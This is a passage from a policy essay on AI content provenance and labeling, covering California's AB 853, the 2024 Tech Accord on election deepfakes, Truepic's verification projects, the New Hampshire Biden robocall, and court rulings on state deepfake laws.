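Only the last row matches what McGregor asked for. It also specifies several things he left open, including how large a platform has to be to be covered and what it may do with a credential. It partly addresses WITNESS's worry about exposing photographers, because the display duty covers data about the device or AI system but not data that could identify a person. It can't do much about a screenshot that has lost its credential.

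AB 853 also goes further than the EU on open-weight models. From the same date in January, a website that offers models for download may not knowingly provide a generator that fails to mark its output. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must have the devices add provenance data to what they capture by default, and must let users turn this off. That would create a market for the kind of capture software Truepic sells.

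California's law may put less pressure on platforms than it appears to. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one continuing violation would cost a platform about $1.8 million a year. The EU could fine a company with $100 billion in annual revenue up to $3 billion. California's fines could approach that amount only if a court counted every unlabeled post as a separate violation.

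## Election deepfakes: the warnings and the record

Politicians who wanted labels on AI content often cited the danger to elections, but McGregor rarely did. His clearest remarks on politics come from the April 2023 interview with Hendrix, in which he brought up the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest. He feared that lost trust would harm people's decisions, including "political decisions". Trump responded to the arrest pictures with a fake of his own, which showed him kneeling in prayer. In *Deepfakes & Elections*, a list he compiled for Truepic, Farid (2024) pointed out the deformed fingers in that image and the distorted faces in the background.

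McGregor is not known to have commented publicly on the 2024 campaigns. The closest he came was in a press release that April, when the Schick video was nominated for a Webby Award. Truepic (2024) quoted him on the "potentially devastating impact on our information ecosystem and society at large", but he did not mention voting.

Others at Truepic, and guests in its newsletters, talked about elections much more than McGregor did. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ibrahim (2023) told senators that people rely on digital content to decide whom to vote for, and that democracies were at risk unless the origins of that content became transparent. In a January newsletter from Truepic (2024), Walter Pasquarelli, a policy adviser, wrote that AI disinformation might have its greatest impact yet in 2024.

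### The Tech Accord

On February 16, 2024, Truepic and 19 other companies signed a voluntary agreement on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference. The signers included OpenAI, Google, Meta, TikTok and X, and seven more companies joined later. The agreement covered convincing AI-generated media that faked candidates or election officials, or that misled people about when, where and how to vote.

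The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) set signers a goal of attaching signals that show the origin of content "where appropriate and technically feasible". The rest of the text is similarly qualified. AI companies would be "working toward" machine-readable marks. Platforms would be "seeking to detect" deceptive content, an effort that "might" include reading other companies' marks, and their response "may" include telling viewers that AI made it. The accord therefore made it optional for platforms to display the marks, the step McGregor thought was missing. It also left out models meant mainly for research or business customers, and its commitments ran only through 2024.

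Bond (2024) reported in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* that the companies had mostly listed work already underway and had not spelled out any enforcement. The advocacy group Public Citizen welcomed the accord but said self-policing was "not enough". Lisa Gilbert, its executive vice president, urged the companies in *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* (Public Citizen, 2024) to support pending laws on political deepfakes and to hold back text-to-video tools until adequate safeguards existed. OpenAI had unveiled its video generator Sora the day before.

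The companies' promises were hard to check. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the signers in May 2024 and found "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement" in their replies, according to his office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024). *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, compared the companies' own reports with the accord's eight commitments. Fewer than half of the companies had sent an update for the accord's website, and outsiders often had no way to verify what companies reported.

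Truepic met five of the six commitments that applied to it and failed the one on transparency to the public, according to detailed ratings from the Brennan Center (2025). But the researchers accepted each company's account as given, so the score measures how fully Truepic described its work.

### What Truepic did

Truepic's election work mainly aimed to prove that genuine material was genuine. With Microsoft, it built a phone app that signs photos, video and audio as someone records them. The app was part of a set of tools for campaigns, newsrooms and election authorities. Another tool let them add credentials to existing files, and a public website let anyone check the credentials. In *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* (2024), Microsoft offered the tools free through 2024, but only in a private preview, and conceded that credentials alone were "not a panacea"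 for deepfakes.

Truepic also worked with Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. Candidates who filled in Ballotpedia's questionnaire confirmed their submission by taking verified photos with Truepic's software. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), Truepic said more than 8,000 candidates had been verified. The verification makes it harder for an impostor to write a candidate's profile, but it doesn't address fake videos of the candidate on Facebook.

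The third project was in Venezuela, where the Carter Center, which observes elections around the world, sent a team to monitor the July 2024 presidential election. Truepic supplied the team with software for taking signed pictures around the country. The Center had never used provenance technology before. Venezuela is a good place to try it because a government accused of fraud has a strong reason to call the evidence fake.

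All of these measure activity. Truepic's report did not include how many voters checked a credential or whether a signed picture ever settled a dispute. A campaign's signature also helps only with the campaign's own material. The campaign can point out that it never signed a fake recording of its candidate, but it also would not have signed a genuine recording that someone made secretly at a fundraiser.

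### Counting deepfakes in 2024

At a Senate hearing in April 2024, Richard Blumenthal predicted "a deluge of deception, disinformation, and deepfakes" (Iyer, 2024, *Transcript*). The federal agency responsible for election security, however, expected generative AI to amplify existing risks rather than create new ones, Bond reported, and several state election officials agreed.

Farid's list gives an idea of what researchers were finding early in the campaign. He collected known examples connected with the US presidential race, then examined them for physical errors and ran detection models on some of them. The list has 24 entries from February 2023 to March 2024:

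- In eight cases the maker disclosed the fake. One was a Republican attack ad with the notice "Built entirely with AI imagery".
- One was obvious satire, an audio clip posted by Trump in which Elon Musk talks with Satan and Adolf Hitler.
- One was probably real. Video showed what looked like bruises or blood on Trump's hand, and when a reporter asked about it, he said, "Maybe it was AI."
- The other 14 had no clear disclosure, though Farid could not tell whether AI was involved in at least one of them, a doctored speech by Kamala Harris.

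The Trump video is a small example of the liar's dividend, and it supports McGregor's worry about real footage better than the arrest pictures do. But the list includes only cases that somebody noticed, and it ends seven months before the election.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed the 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected from that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate speeches. For the deceptive half, they estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI and concluded that it would usually have been cheap. Someone who wants to mislead voters can hire an impersonator or put a false caption on an old photo, and labels on AI content would not apply to either.

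*AI image deception concerns from elections to natural disasters*, Truepic's October 2024 newsletter, cited a far higher count from a study by the video-editing company Kapwing, which found more than 12,000 deepfakes of Trump alone. The totals differ so much because WIRED's journalists were collecting notable political cases, while a count of every Trump deepfake includes jokes that hardly anyone saw. Neither total is an estimate of how many voters were deceived.

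After the elections, the Brennan Center wrote that there was no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election. Such evidence would be very hard to get, because ballots are secret, fakes spread in private messages that researchers can't see, and nobody knows how the same people would have voted without them. The Brennan Center still considers the threat serious because it thinks AI is eroding trust in information. It may be right, but that harm is even harder to measure than an effect on votes. The record counts against predictions that deepfakes would be widespread in the 2024 elections, but it can't rule out damage in a close local race that no reporters covered.

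### A phone call in New Hampshire

The best-known deceptive case of that year was a recorded phone message in what sounded like President Biden's voice. Thousands of New Hampshire residents began receiving it two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. A street magician had made the recording with voice-cloning software, which researchers believed came from ElevenLabs. The company signed the Tech Accord a few weeks later.

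People disagreed about how convincing the call was. Farid called the quality "quite low", and his models identified the voice as AI-generated with high confidence. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who first heard it at the April hearing, said it was impossible to tell that it wasn't Biden. A voter who answered the phone during dinner probably heard it much as Klobuchar did.

Image provenance could not have helped, and audio provenance would have helped little. The C2PA standard covers sound files, as Ibrahim told the Senate, so the voice generator could have signed the recording. But a phone call carries only the sound, so the credential would have been lost when the caller played the file, and an ordinary phone could not have displayed it anyway. An audio watermark might have survived the call, but someone would have had to record the message and run the right detector on it. That could help investigators,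 but only after the voter had heard the message.

Phone networks have their own signing system. An American carrier can attach to a call a signed statement of how sure it is that the caller has the right to use the displayed number. The caller in New Hampshire had faked the number of a former state Democratic Party leader. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the carrier Lingo Telecom still gave the calls the highest level of assurance. It later paid $1 million to settle the case. McGregor's plan has the same weakness, because the reliability of a signature depends on how well the signer checks what it signs.

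Ordinary investigation worked better, and within about two weeks New Hampshire's attorney general had named Lingo and another company as the businesses behind the calls. The FCC ruled that month that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the message, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in 2025. No one knows how many people stayed home because of the call.

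### The 2026 midterms

Warner raised the subject again in March, before the 2026 midterms, in a letter complaining about AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The videos came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's official Senate campaign arm. Warner called the Tech Accord and C2PA useful but "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation". He also wanted companies to give victims better ways to report fakes and to open public databases of synthetic media that broke the rules, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. In June, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked technology companies to label content and to commit to the accord for future elections, because the original promises had expired.

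Political groups had made such material in the previous presidential race too. In a July 2023 ad on Farid's list, a group supporting Ron DeSantis used an AI copy of Trump's voice. The group planned to spend at least $1 million showing the ad in Iowa.

Cases like these weaken the usual objection to McGregor, that people who make deceptive deepfakes will not label them. Party committees and political groups are identifiable organizations with lawyers, and a disclosure law could apply to them directly if courts uphold it. If they use mainstream AI tools, platforms can also show viewers a label, provided the marks those tools add remain intact.

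### Why courts treat bans and labels differently

At least 20 states had passed laws on election deepfakes by 2025, according to Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI*. Some states restrict the content itself. Texas, for example, makes it a crime to distribute certain deepfake videos in the 30 days before an election. Other states, such as Michigan, require a label.

California enacted two laws on deceptive election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2839 let people sue over them and required labels on parodies. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. A video creator who calls himself "Mr. Reagan" had already published a parody ad in which a cloned Kamala Harris calls herself the "ultimate diversity hire". He sued, and in October Judge John Mendez called AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked most of it.

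The First Amendment protects much false speech. Stewart and Littau trace the modern rule to *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A ban on political deepfakes restricts speech because of its content, so the state has to prove that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work. In politics, such a measure usually exists because the candidate can answer the lie. Defamation and fraud are still punishable, but both require proof of more than falsehood.

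A disclosure duty lets speakers publish but requires them to add a notice. Courts consider whether the notice is factual, what purpose it serves and how much it burdens the message. California's label requirement for parodies failed because the lettering would have filled the whole screen in the Harris video. But Mendez left in place, at that stage, a requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only messages, which would have covered something like the Biden call. A short factual notice therefore has a better chance than a ban of surviving a constitutional challenge, though a court could still strike it down. Stewart and Littau found serious constitutional problems with most of the provisions they reviewed, which included mandatory disclaimers. They preferred watermarks from AI companies and labels from online services, which is close to what McGregor wanted.

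Platforms can also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In August 2025, Mendez struck down AB 2655 on that ground, without deciding the free-speech question. He also issued a final ruling against AB 2839 that month. California's newer law on provenance, AB 853, requires less of platforms than AB 2655 did. They have to show data already in the file, but do not have to judge whether a post is deceptive. That should make the law easier to defend, although a platform could still argue that the state is forcing it to speak.
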